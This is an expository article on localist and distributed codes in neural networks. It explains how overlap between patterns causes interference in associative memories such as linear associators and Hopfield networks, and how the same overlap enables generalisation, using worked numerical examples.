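# Localist and distributed representations in neural networks, and why the orthogonality of codes matters

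## Patterns, overlap and what "localist" and "distributed" mean

An artificial neural network represents things (words, faces, numbers, properties of an image) as patterns of activity across many simple processing elements. In a localist code, the patterns for different things don't overlap. In the simplest case, each thing has its own element. In a distributed code, the patterns overlap, so the same elements help represent many things. Psychologists and computer scientists argued over the two kinds of code in the 1980s, while building networks to model human memory, and researchers who try to read the internal states of language models now face the same question. Overlap can make stored items interfere with one another, but what a network learns about one thing can also carry over to similar things. Overlap also affects how many things a network of a given size can represent, and how easily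 a person can tell from the activity what it is representing.

### Units, patterns and inner products

Researchers call the processing elements units. Each unit holds one number, its activation, and passes it to other units over connections of different strengths, called weights. Blank (1997), in *Learning to See Analogies*, a doctoral thesis about a network that solves analogy problems, describes the usual arrangement. Units sit in layers. The input layer receives its activations from outside, and every later unit works out its own in two steps. It first multiplies each incoming activation by the weight on that connection and adds up the products:

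net input = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

It then passes the sum through an activation function, often the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training changes the weights step by step to bring the output closer to the desired output.

A pattern is the ordered list of activations in a layer. It is also a vector, an arrow in a space with one axis per unit, so the patterns of a two-unit layer are arrows in a plane. We can compare two patterns by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. The sum is called their inner product, or overlap. For (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) it is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. For (1, 0) and (0, 1) it is 0, which means that the arrows are at right angles, or orthogonal. These three patterns all have length 1, and the overlap of two such patterns ranges from 1 if they are identical to −1 if they are opposite.

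The net input is also an inner product, between the pattern in the layer below and the unit's weights, so overlap between patterns affects how units respond. A unit with weights (1, 0) is suited to detecting the pattern (1, 0), which gives it a net input of 1. The pattern (0, 1) gives it a net input of 0. The pattern (0.6, 0.8) gives it 0.6, more than half of the full response, even though (1, 0) is absent.

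### Three definitions

Blank defines the two kinds of code by this geometry. A localist scheme gives all the relevant entities orthogonal patterns, and a distributed scheme gives them non-orthogonal ones. Blank's example is a small network that adds one to a number. It takes a number from 0 to 6 and has to produce the next number in binary. The designer can choose how to present the input, and Blank sets out three ways:

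| Number | Binary input | One-hot input | Two-unit input | Desired output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 0.1 0.5 | 0 0 1 |
| 1 | 0 0 1 | 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 | 0.4 0.3 | 0 1 0 |
| 2 | 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 | 0.3 0.7 | 0 1 1 |
| 3 | 0 1 1 | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 0.6 0.9 | 1 0 0 |
| 4 | 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 0.7 0.8 | 1 0 1 |
| 5 | 1 0 1 | 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 | 0.5 0.4 | 1 1 0 |
| 6 | 1 1 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 | 0.2 0.1 | 1 1 1 |

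The one-hot code is the simplest localist code. Each number has its own unit, and all other units stay at zero. The units are out of numerical order, but this makes no difference because any two of these patterns have an overlap of zero. The other two codes are distributed in Blank's sense.

They are distributed to very different extents, though. In the binary code, 1 and 2 have the patterns 001 and 010, which are orthogonal, while 1 and 3 (001 and 011) share an active unit. A single label hides this, so it is better to write down every pairwise inner product in a table, known as the Gram matrix. Here it is for the binary code, leaving out 0, whose all-zero pattern overlaps with nothing:

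| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **2** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **3** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **4** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **5** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **6** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The diagonal holds each pattern's overlap with itself. Of the fifteen pairs off the diagonal, six are orthogonal. The neighbours 3 and 4 are orthogonal while 3 and 5 overlap, so overlap here comes from the binary notation and is a poor guide to numerical closeness. The Gram matrix for the one-hot code has ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. In the two-unit code every pair overlaps, because no two arrows are more than about 52 degrees apart, and those for 1 and 5 point in almost the same direction.

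The better-known definition is older and is based on how many units represent each entity. In their 1986 chapter *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart called a representation local if it uses one unit for each entity. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many entities. They admitted that the distinction can blur. If activity spreads from the unit for one concept to the units for similar concepts, thinking of that concept activates many units, much as in a distributed code.

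Current authors mostly follow this second usage. *Localist LLMs with Recruitment Learning* (2025) calls units "localist" when they are dedicated to specific concepts, and *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes distributed representation as the use of combinations of neuron activations to represent concepts.

A third definition calls a unit localist if someone can interpret it by itself. Roy (2017), in *The Theory of Localist Representation and of a Purely Abstract Cognitive System*, holds that localist units have "meaning and interpretation" and distributed ones do not, and cites several earlier authors who agree. On this view, an observer who sees one active unit in a distributed code cannot say what it stands for without knowing the state of the others. Roy uses this criterion to argue that the brain is localist, and the dispute over that claim depends on recordings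 from single cells.

This criterion is harder to apply than it looks. In the binary code above, the last unit is active for 1, 3 and 5, so it can be interpreted as "odd", yet the code as a whole is a standard example of a distributed code. Spratling and Johnson (2004), in *Neural Coding Strategies and Mechanisms of Competition*, object more generally that anyone could turn a distributed code into a local one by inventing a word for whatever a unit responds to. They also reject counting how many units are active. Their example is a network with one unit per letter. The code looks local when the network is shown one letter, because one unit responds, and distributed when it is shown two, because two units respond, although the network itself has not changed. They conclude that "local" and "distributed" describe how a network represents a given stimulus, and that a single network can use both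 kinds of representation.

Blank's definition partly shares this problem. If the entities are the letters a and b, with patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1), the code is localist. But if the pair "ab" counts as a third entity, with pattern (1, 1), it overlaps with both of the others. A claim about orthogonality therefore has to list the entities it covers. Given that list, anyone can compute whether the patterns are orthogonal without judging what counts as meaningful. For that reason, "localist" has Blank's meaning below unless qualified.

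### Orthogonal patterns spread over many units

The same code can be localist under one definition and distributed under another, even in a layer of two units. Suppose entity A has the pattern (1, 0) and entity B has the pattern (0, 1). Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees turns A into (0.71, 0.71) and B into (−0.71, 0.71), to two decimals. Their inner product is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, so the code is still localist in Blank's sense. But it is now distributed in Hinton and colleagues' sense, since both units respond to both entities.

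Interpreting a single unit also fails, for example when both entities are present. If A is present with strength a and B with strength b, and their patterns add, the first unit's activation is 0.71(a − b) and the second's is 0.71(a + b). A zero on the first unit might mean that neither entity is present, or that both are present equally. But the inner product of the whole layer's activations with A's pattern is exactly a, whatever the value of b, so a unit in the next layer with weights (0.71, 0.71) would receive an input that depends on A and not on B.

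In *Toy Models of Superposition*, a study of what very small networks learn to represent, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) make the general point that all codes built from orthogonal directions are equivalent for a linear readout, meaning a weighted sum of activations. Every unit can take part in representing every input without interference. Such a rotated code looks unreadable to someone who inspects one unit at a time, but a change of axes turns it back into a one-hot code.

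Elhage and colleagues argue that whether the direction of the axes matters depends on what happens to the layer's activations next. Where only weighted sums act on them, as with the vectors that language models use for words, one can rotate all the patterns and undo the rotation in the following weights without changing what the network computes. Where an activation function acts on each unit separately, a rotation generally changes the result. The individual units are then special directions (a "privileged basis"), which encourages training to align what the network represents with them, though it often doesn't.

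The rotated code also needs negative activations. If all activations are zero or positive, every term in the inner product is too, so two patterns are orthogonal only if no unit is active in both. The activations of logistic units and the firing rates of brain cells are never negative, so for them the first two definitions nearly coincide, except that one entity may have several units to itself.

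Trained networks often depart from the one-hot code in both ways at once. In *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, Bau (2024) presents students with the puzzle that directions which seem to represent independent properties do not in general match single units and are not orthogonal to each other.

### Composition and superposition

Even among codes with real overlap, "distributed" covers two different strategies. Simon Thorpe illustrated them clearly in 1989 with a set of examples for a neuroscience audience. The examples use sixteen objects, four shapes in each of four colours, and units that are either on or off.

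| Thorpe's name for the code | Units | What a green square switches on |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | one "green square" unit |
| Semi-local | 8 | the "green" unit and the "square" unit |
| Semi-distributed | fewer than 8 | two units that jointly mean green, two that jointly mean square |
| Highly distributed | 4 | its own combination of the four units |

It is natural to read the table as a scale, with each code a little more distributed than the one above it. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, an informal note by one of the authors of *Toy Models of Superposition*, argues that the semi-local and the highly distributed code are doing different things. (Olah sets the rotated code aside as a trivial third case, since rotation leaves the geometry as it was.)

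The semi-local code uses composition, representing each object as a combination of features, which are properties of the input such as "green" or "square". Two different objects overlap by 1 if they share a colour or a shape and by 0 otherwise, so overlap in this code does follow resemblance. The feature patterns are orthogonal, so the code is localist for features and distributed for objects.

Composition limits what a single unit in the next layer can detect, as Olah points out. With the local code, the unit can select any set of objects, for instance black circles and white triangles but neither black triangles nor white circles. It cannot select that set with the semi-local code, where its net input for a black circle is the weight from "black" plus the weight from "circle", and likewise for the other objects. The net inputs for the two objects it should accept add up to the sum of all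 four weights, and so do the net inputs for the two it should reject, so no threshold can be below both net inputs in the first pair and above both in the second.

The flexibility of the local code can also mislead an observer. A weighted sum of its activations can detect "red" without error by adding up the four units for red objects, but Olah doubts that the code should be said to have a "red" feature. Being able to read a property out of a layer is weak evidence that the network represents it as a separate component.

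The highly distributed code uses superposition, meaning that it stores recoverable items along overlapping directions because there are more items than units. (The word also has an older, broader use. According to LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations*, two concepts are superposed if the same resources represent both, and the philosopher Tim van Gelder pointed out in 1991 that superposition comes in degrees.) Four on–off units have 2⁴ = 16 states, enough for sixteen objects that need not resemble each other. But a weighted sum can no longer pick out most colours or shapes in general, and there is no sensible pattern for something in between, such as a square with rounded corners.

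The two strategies compete because they use the same limited set of states. A layer of m on–off units has 2ᵐ states. If n features can occur in any combination, the layer must distinguish 2ⁿ combinations, so n cannot be larger than m. If the items never combine, each needs only one state, so the layer can represent 2ᵐ items, though reading them out takes more than a weighted sum. Four units can therefore represent either four features that combine freely or sixteen items that appear one at a time. Authors often credit distributed codes both with generalising to new cases and with holding more features than units. Olah objects that generalisation comes from composition and the extra capacity from superposition, so more of one tends to mean less of the other.

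The best strategy for a network therefore depends on how often things occur together. Elhage and colleagues give an example from the brain for each extreme. Cells that encode the spatial frequencies in a patch of an image can use little superposition, because they must be able to represent white noise, which contains all frequencies at once. At the other extreme, reaching for one of several well-separated targets allows more superposition, because an arm can go to only one target at a time.

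Most cases probably fall somewhere in between. The eight units of the semi-local code have 256 states, but single coloured objects use only sixteen of them. If objects only ever appear one at a time, the other 240 are unused, so Thorpe's semi-distributed code can manage with fewer units. It keeps colour and shape separate, as composition requires, but the four colours share one group of units and the four shapes share another. In Olah's labelling, units A and B together mean "green", and units D and E together mean "square". The meaning belongs to a direction across several units, not to any single unit. The directions for different colours can overlap safely because an object has only one colour. The same reasoning applies to sparse features, of which only a few are active at once, and how far it extends depends on how many nearly orthogonal directions a layer can hold.

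## How overlap between patterns corrupts stored associations

The linear associator is the simplest network that can store pairs of patterns and produce one when it receives the other, such as a name when it receives a face. It has an input layer, an output layer and no activation function, so each output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, worked out how overlap between the input patterns corrupts the network's recall.

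### The interference term

To store a pair, we multiply the activation of each input unit by the activation we want from each output unit, and add the product to the weight between the two. This is a Hebbian rule, after the psychologist Donald Hebb, because a connection grows when the units at both ends are active together. Storing more pairs means adding more products to the same weights. With inputs x₁ to x_P and targets t₁ to t_P, the weight matrix is

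W = t₁x₁ᵀ + t₂x₂ᵀ + … + t_P x_Pᵀ

If we now present input xⱼ, the output is

Wxⱼ = (xⱼ·xⱼ) tⱼ + the sum of (xₖ·xⱼ) tₖ over every other item k

The first term is the correct target, multiplied by the squared length of xⱼ, which is 1 if all inputs have length 1. The remaining terms are interference, which Kohonen called crosstalk. They add every other stored target to the output, each scaled by the overlap between its input and the one presented.

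The two inputs from the previous section, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), have an overlap of 0.6. The network has one output unit, which should give 1 for the first input and −1 for the second. The summed weights are 1 × (1, 0) − 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.4, −0.8). The first input produces 0.4, which is its target of 1 plus 0.6 times the other target of −1. The second input produces −0.4. If both targets had been 1, the same overlap would have raised both outputs to 1.6.

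If the inputs are orthogonal, the interference term is zero and recall is exact. This includes the rotated code from the previous section. With the same two targets, the inputs (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71) give weights of (1.41, 0), which return 1 and −1 up to rounding. Recall depends on the Gram matrix of the inputs. But Hinton and colleagues pointed out that orthogonality also removes the automatic generalisation that overlap provides.

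### Correcting the weights

Exact recall is possible with inputs that aren't orthogonal, as long as they are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Instead of building the weights from the inputs themselves, we use a readout vector for each item whose inner product is 1 with that item's input and 0 with the other input. For the inputs (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the readout vectors are (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25). Multiplying each by its target output and adding the results gives the weights 1 × (1, −0.75) − 1 × (0, 1.25) = (1, −2), which return exactly 1 for the first input and −1 for the second.

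Mathematicians call such readout vectors the dual of the input patterns. When the inputs are linearly independent, we can compute the readout vectors by inverting the Gram matrix. Here its rows are (1, 0.6) and (0.6, 1), and the inverse has rows (1.5625, −0.9375) and (−0.9375, 1.5625). Each row of the inverse gives the weights for combining the inputs into one readout vector. The first row gives 1.5625 × (1, 0) − 0.9375 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1, −0.75), the vector above. Each readout vector subtracts just enough of the other pattern so that it gives zero response to that pattern.

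Kohonen and Ruohonen (1973) put this in general form in *Representation of Associated Data by Matrix Operators*. The best weights are the matrix of targets times the pseudoinverse of the matrix of inputs, which extends the ordinary inverse and exists for every matrix. These weights give perfect recall if the inputs are linearly independent, and otherwise the smallest possible total squared error. A layer of N units can represent at most N linearly independent patterns, so once our two-unit network recalls its first two inputs correctly, its output for any third is fixed. For example, (0, 1) equals 1.25 times the second input minus 0.75 times the first, so its output must be −1.25 − 0.75 = −2, whatever its target.

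Even after the correction, overlap makes recall in this example more sensitive to noise, because it requires larger weights. Their squared length is 1² + 2² = 5, while two orthonormal inputs (orthogonal and of length 1) with the same targets would need only 2. If each input activation carries independent random noise of equal variance, the noise variance in the output is that variance times the squared length of the weights, so it is two and a half times as large here as in the orthonormal case. For two inputs of length 1 with overlap c and opposite targets of 1 and −1, the squared length is 2/(1 − c), which is 20 at an overlap of 0.9 and 200 at 0.99. Nearly identical inputs that need different answers can therefore be recalled in principle, but in practice a little noise can ruin the recall. If both targets are 1, however, the squared length at an overlap of 0.6 is only 1.25, so similar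 inputs with the same answer need smaller weights than orthogonal ones and produce less output noise.

The pseudoinverse needs all the pairs at once. The delta rule reaches the same weights by correcting errors one item at a time. It compares the current output with the target and changes the weights by

learning rate × (target − output) × input

Here are the first steps for our two items, starting from zero weights with a learning rate of 1:

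| Step | Item | Output before the step | Error | Weights after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | 0 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | second | 0.6 | −1.6 | (0.04, −1.28) |
| 3 | first | 0.04 | 0.96 | (1, −1.28) |
| 4 | second | −0.42 | −0.58 | (0.65, −1.74) |
| 5 | first | 0.65 | 0.35 | (1, −1.74) |

Each step makes the output for one item exactly right but introduces some error in the other. From step 3 on, each round multiplies this error by 0.36, the square of the overlap, and the weights approach (1, −2) as long as the network keeps training on both items. With orthogonal inputs, one round would be enough. With an overlap of 0.99, the factor is 0.98, so learning is slow.

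*Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, a 2025 review, describes the delta rule as an improved way of writing to Kohonen's memory. It derives the rule from a regression problem and explains that the rule adds only the difference between the value to be stored and the value the memory already returns. Storing the same pair twice with the plain Hebbian rule doubles its contribution, but with the delta rule and a learning rate of 1, the second presentation changes nothing.

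### Random patterns and the Hopfield limit

A layer of N units can hold at most N orthogonal patterns, and these have to be chosen deliberately. It is more realistic to assume random patterns, each a list of N activations that are either +1 or −1. The overlap of two such patterns is a sum of N random signs, so its size is typically about √N, while a pattern's overlap with itself is N. For 1,000 units, the relative overlap is around 0.03.

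One overlap of this size is harmless, but many small overlaps add up. *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology* (2025) treats their sum as a random walk. With P patterns stored in N units, the interference on each unit is the sum of (P − 1)N random steps, and its typical size relative to the correct signal grows like √(P/N). For 100 patterns in 1,000 units, this ratio is about 0.32. A unit gets the wrong sign only if the interference opposes the signal and is larger than it, which happens to fewer than one unit in a thousand. At 500 patterns, the ratio is about 0.71, and roughly 8% of the units get the wrong sign.

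These estimates matter most for the Hopfield network, which the physicist John Hopfield introduced in 1982. It has a single layer in which every unit is connected to every other, and it uses the Hebbian rule to store each pattern as its own target. Each unit repeatedly adds up its inputs and switches on if the sum is above a threshold, or off if it isn't. Given a damaged pattern, the network should settle into the stored one. The teaching paper *Learning About Learning* (Caprioti, Haas and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a 10 by 10 grid of units stores the letters H and X, then settles into H when started from a corrupted H.

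Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, tested how many random patterns a network could store. In a network of 100 units, 5 stored patterns were almost always stable. With 10, the noise estimate for the model's on–off units gave a 40% chance that all 100 units of a pattern would stay correct, and the simulations gave about 60%. With 15, about half the patterns led to stable states with fewer than five errors, and the rest led to quite different states. Hopfield put the limit at about 0.15N patterns for a network of N units. Storing more than that makes all patterns, old and new, irretrievable unless the network has some way to forget.

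Other researchers had meanwhile proved that the stored patterns are stable only if there are fewer than N/(2 ln N) of them, which seemed to contradict Hopfield. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, resolved the conflict with methods from the physics of disordered magnets. The N/(2 ln N) limit applies if every unit must be right. If small errors are allowed, the network can store up to 0.138N random patterns, with a stable state very close to each one and at most 1.5% of the units wrong. These states vanish abruptly above 0.138N.

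The abruptness comes from feedback. At the limit, the random-walk estimate is that only about 0.4% of the units are wrong after one update. But these errors disturb other units at the next update, and the network settles with 1.5% of its units wrong. With slightly more interference, the errors keep multiplying until the state no longer resembles the pattern.

A better storage rule raises the limit, as a review by Tyulmankov (2024), in *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity*, shows. The last column below applies each formula to a network of 1,000 units:

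| Storage rule | Stored patterns | Standard of recall | Limit | For N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hebbian sum | random | every unit right | N/(2 ln N) | 72 |
| Hebbian sum | random | up to 1.5% of units wrong | 0.138N | 138 |
| Pseudoinverse | linearly independent | every unit right | N | 1,000 |
| Best possible weights | random | stable if started exactly at the pattern | 2N | 2,000 |

The higher capacities have drawbacks. The pseudoinverse rule needs information about all the patterns to set a single weight, which makes it implausible as a model of learning in the brain. As the number of stored patterns approaches 2N, the network can still hold a pattern it is given in full, but the range of damaged versions it can correct shrinks to nothing.

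### Patterns that resemble each other

Patterns from real data are rarely random. Two brain scans look alike for good reasons, and a larger layer won't make the resemblance go away. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometry-Based Capacity Theory for Finite-Feature Associative Memory*, separate this systematic overlap from the accidental kind. In the memory that they analyse, R units compute random nonlinear functions of each input, and a Hebbian sum links the resulting patterns to their targets. As R grows, the overlap between the patterns for items i and k settles at a fixed similarity Kᵢₖ, which depends on the inputs and on the chosen type of function. If the targets are random, the cosine of the angle between the recalled output and the correct target is approximately

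1 / √(1 + (P − 1)/R + the sum of Kᵢₖ² over every other item k)

The term (P − 1)/R is accidental interference, which shrinks as units are added. Without systematic overlap, reaching a cosine of 0.95 takes about 9.3 units per stored item. The last term doesn't depend on R, so it sets a ceiling on the cosine. Twelve other items, each with a similarity of 0.1, together add 0.12 to the sum, which is enough to keep the cosine below 0.95 in a layer of any size.

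Zhang and colleagues tested the formula on synthetic patterns, on the internal patterns of several image-recognition networks and on medical scans, and its predictions closely matched the measured recall. The formula implies that recall can be improved by adding units if accidental interference dominates, or by changing the patterns if systematic overlap dominates. The patterns can be changed, for instance, by subtracting their common average or by rescaling them so that their main directions of variation count equally.

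### Why sparse patterns help

Using patterns with few active units also reduces overlap. Kohonen observed that patterns with many zeros are usually close to orthogonal. Two random patterns with 20 active units out of 1,000 share 0.4 active units on average, so their overlap is about 2% of a pattern's overlap with itself. If each pattern had 500 active units, this figure would be 50%.

Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins took advantage of this in a network they published in 1969, in which each weight is either on or off. Storing a pair turns on the weight between each active input unit and each active output unit, and weights that are already on stay on. At recall, an output unit becomes active only if its weights from all the active input units are on.

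To estimate the capacity, suppose each layer has N units and each pattern activates a of them. One random pair turns on a given switch with probability a²/N², so after P pairs the switch is still off with probability about e^(−Pa²/N²). Half the switches are on when P = 0.69 × (N/a)². At that point, an output unit that should stay silent becomes active only if all a switches linking it to active input units are on, which has a probability of about 1 in 2ᵃ. With 1,000 units in each layer and 20 active, the network holds about 1,700 pairs and makes roughly one mistake in a thousand recalls.

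That is more than ten times the 138 patterns of a Hopfield network of the same width, but part of the Willshaw network's gain comes from storing patterns that each contain less information. Choosing 20 units out of 1,000 takes about 140 bits, while a random pattern of 1,000 plus and minus ones takes 1,000 bits.

Sparsity also has to match the storage rule. Tyulmankov notes that a Hopfield network with the standard Hebbian rule performs much worse on sparse patterns and stores at most a fixed number of them, however many units it has. This happens because the network writes an inactive unit as −1, not 0, so two patterns that are −1 almost everywhere are nearly the same vector, and the off-diagonal entries of their Gram matrix are large. With 2% of the units active, the relative overlap of two random patterns is 0.02 if inactive means 0, and 0.92 if inactive means −1. Storing sparse patterns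 in a Hopfield network requires a different learning rule and different thresholds.

### How a steep readout suppresses interference

Besides preventing or subtracting interference, a network can tolerate it if the next step ignores small contributions. Hopfield gave the example of a cue that mixes 0.6 of one stored input with 0.4 of another. A linear associator outputs the same mixture of the two targets, which is generally meaningless. A network of threshold units will probably settle on the first target alone.

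How much this helps depends on what the output is used for. Suppose a linear memory only has to give the correct target a higher score than the other P − 1 stored targets, not reproduce it exactly, where a target's score is its inner product with the output. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026) proved in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* that, for inputs and targets drawn from a Gaussian distribution and in the limit of large networks, suitable weights exist if N² is above 2P ln P and don't exist if it is below.

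The number of pairs the network can store grows almost with the square of the layer's width, N, far faster than in the Hopfield network. A stored pair disturbs the score of a wrong target only if its input overlaps with the one presented and its target overlaps with the wrong one. Each overlap is about 1/√N, so one pair contributes about 1/N, and P pairs together contribute about √P/N. The correct target scores about 1, but it must exceed the highest score among the wrong targets, which is about √(2 ln P) times the typical one. The limit is reached when √(2P ln P)/N equals 1, which is at roughly 46,000 pairs for 1,000 units.

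The plain Hebbian sum reaches only a quarter of this density, since it needs N² above 8P ln P to recall every item correctly. Near the optimal threshold it still recalls most items correctly, and Barnfield and colleagues repair the few failures by setting aside a small block of units for extra corrections. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, derived the same threshold from a simplified version of the problem in which each input has its own set of competing targets. They also found that Hebbian storage leaves the correct scores widely scattered, with some far higher than they need to be and others too low, while the optimal weights lift every correct score just above its strongest competitor.

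Modern Hopfield networks, also called dense associative memories, reduce interference by applying a steep function to the cue's overlap with each stored pattern before adding up the results. *Long Sequence Hopfield Memory* (2023) applies this method to sequences, using power and exponential functions. Suppose 10,000 random patterns are stored in 1,000 units. If the network simply adds up the overlaps, interference is about 3.2 times as large as the signal and recall fails. If it cubes them first, the correct pattern's overlap of 1 stays 1, while an overlap of 0.03 becomes 0.00003, and total interference drops to about 0.012. Capacity grows as a power of the number of units when the function is a power, and exponentially when it is an exponential.

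Even with these capacities, the size of a hidden layer limits the number of patterns the network can store, as Tyulmankov points out. In the simplest version, that layer has one unit for each stored pattern, and the steeper the function, the closer the layer's activity comes to a one-hot code. The network avoids interference between distributed patterns by passing them through a nearly localist layer.

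Attention, the mechanism by which most language models look up earlier parts of a text, works in much the same way. It compares a cue with a list of stored inputs, called keys, and averages their associated targets with weights proportional to e^(β × overlap), where β sets the steepness. For the earlier keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), with targets 1 and −1, the cue (1, 0) gives an output of only 0.20 when β = 1, worse than the linear associator's 0.4. When β = 10, the first target gets 98% of the weight and the output is 0.96. Keys that overlap more need a larger β. If the two keys had an overlap of 0.99, the same output would require β = 400.

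Attention also has to keep every key, so its memory grows with the length of the text. A variant called linear attention avoids this growth by adding up the products of keys and targets in a matrix of fixed size. Kohonen's memory stores associations in the same way, and Zhang and colleagues note that earlier work found that this kind of memory degrades as overlapping keys accumulate.

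## How overlap lets a network generalise

The overlap that corrupts recall in a linear associator also gives the network an answer for inputs it has never met. Suppose a single output unit starts with zero weights and learns from inputs x₁ to x_P by the delta rule. Every correction adds a multiple of some training input to the weights, so the final weights are a sum c₁x₁ + … + c_P x_P. The output for a new input x is then

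c₁(x₁·x) + c₂(x₂·x) + … + c_P(x_P·x)

Training affects the network's output for a new input only through that input's overlap with the training inputs. If the new input is orthogonal to all of them, training doesn't change the output, however long it lasts. The output stays at 0 if the weights started at 0, or at whatever value the initial weights gave if they started at random. With a one-hot code, every unseen entity is orthogonal to all the training inputs, because its unit was never active during training and the weights leaving that unit never changed.

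### What chimpanzees reveal about gorillas

In a 1986 chapter, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart explained the benefit of overlap with an example about apes. Someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions will probably think it more likely that gorillas like them too. If they then hear that gibbons and orangutans don't like onions, their estimate for gorillas drops, though perhaps not to its original level. Hinton and his colleagues argued that a network will do the same if the patterns for the apes share one part, which represents the type, and differ in another.

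The chapter gives no numbers, but five units are enough to work the example through. One unit is active for every ape, and chimpanzees, gorillas, gibbons and orangutans each have one further unit of their own. Each pattern then has an overlap of 2 with itself and 1 with any other ape. An output unit should give 1 for "likes onions" and 0 for "doesn't". Starting from zero weights, the fact about chimpanzees adds equal amounts to the two weights whose units are active, so each ends up at 0.5. Here are the weights after that fact alone, and after two possible continuations in which the network trains on all three facts until it gets them right:

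| Facts learned | Shared unit | Chimpanzee | Gorilla | Gibbon | Orangutan | Output for gorillas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees like onions | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Gibbons and orangutans don't | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gibbons and orangutans do too | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

In the second row, most of the knowledge has moved from the shared unit to the chimpanzee unit, as if liking onions were specific to chimpanzees. In the third row, it has shifted towards the shared unit and become mostly a fact about apes. This inference results from correcting errors on patterns that share a unit, without anyone having programmed it.

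Without the shared unit, the code is one-hot and gorillas stay at 0 in all three rows. That 0 is also ambiguous, because the network outputs 0 both for an ape it has learned doesn't like onions and for an ape it has learned nothing about.

The more units two items share, the more a fact learned about one carries over to the other. With three shared units instead of one, the first fact alone would give gorillas 0.75.

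### When overlap helps and when it harms

Hinton and colleagues pointed out that orthogonal patterns remove both interference and generalisation, because the two words describe the same effect. We call it interference when the task is to remember a list of unrelated items, and generalisation when the items resemble each other in the relevant way. Learning names is a good example of interference. We can't infer the word for gorillas from the word for chimpanzees, but after learning the word for chimpanzees, the five-unit network would answer "chimpanzee" at half strength when asked to name a gorilla.

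We can work out how much overlap is best in a simple case. Write each property as +1 if an animal has it and −1 if it doesn't, and let the patterns for chimpanzees and gorillas have length 1 and overlap c. After learning one property of chimpanzees with value t, the network predicts ct for gorillas. If the two apes agree on a fraction p of all properties, the average squared error of this prediction is

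1 − 2c(2p − 1) + c²

which is smallest when c = 2p − 1. For apes that agree on 80% of properties, the best overlap is 0.6, and it reduces the error from 1 (the value for orthogonal patterns) to 0.64. If they agree on only 60%, an overlap of 0.6 raises the error to 1.12, which is worse than not generalising at all. If they agree on half, as with arbitrary facts such as names, any overlap does harm. So the overlap between two patterns has to match how similar the entities are in whatever the network must predict, and the same two apes may need a large overlap for questions about diet and none for questions about vocabulary.

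A localist network can also generalise if it uses spreading activation, in which an active unit partly activates the units for similar concepts. Psychologists had used this idea in models of memory since the 1960s. If the gorilla unit passes half of its activation to the chimpanzee unit, and the weight from the chimpanzee unit to "likes onions" is 1, gorillas get an output of 0.5, as in the first row of the table. But the patterns for the two apes then overlap when they reach the output weights, as in a distributed code. Hinton and colleagues saw the main difference as the localist network's use of one unit per concept as a "handle", which makes it easy to attach a purely conventional property like a name. Someone still has to decide which concepts to link and how strongly, which is the same problem as choosing the overlaps in a distributed code.

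### Can hidden layers rescue an orthogonal code?

The formula at the start of this section covers a single layer of weights. In *Generalizing Outside the Training Set*, Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper (2020) tested whether a deeper network could do better. The networks had to rate two-letter words as 1 if the letters match and 0 if they don't. Given that AA and GG are good words and AG is a bad one, most people will immediately say that YY is good and YZ is bad. The networks trained on the matching pairs from AA to XX and 48 mismatched pairs, and then rated words containing Y and Z, which they had never seen.

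The experiment represented each letter as a pattern over 26 units and compared a one-hot code, a rotated code made of random orthogonal patterns, and a distributed code in which each letter switched on three units chosen at random. Networks with one, two and three hidden layers trained 40 times on each code, and all of them learned the training words almost perfectly. With the one-hot and rotated codes, their ratings of the new words showed no discernible pattern. With the distributed code, they rated YY and ZZ higher on average than YZ and ZY, although the ratings didn't reach the correct answers of 1 and 0.

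The orthogonality of the patterns blocks generalisation here, whether or not each letter has its own unit. The rotated code is the most informative of these codes because it rules out another explanation for the one-hot code's failure, that the units for Y and Z were silent throughout training. In the rotated code every unit was active during training, and the networks still failed.

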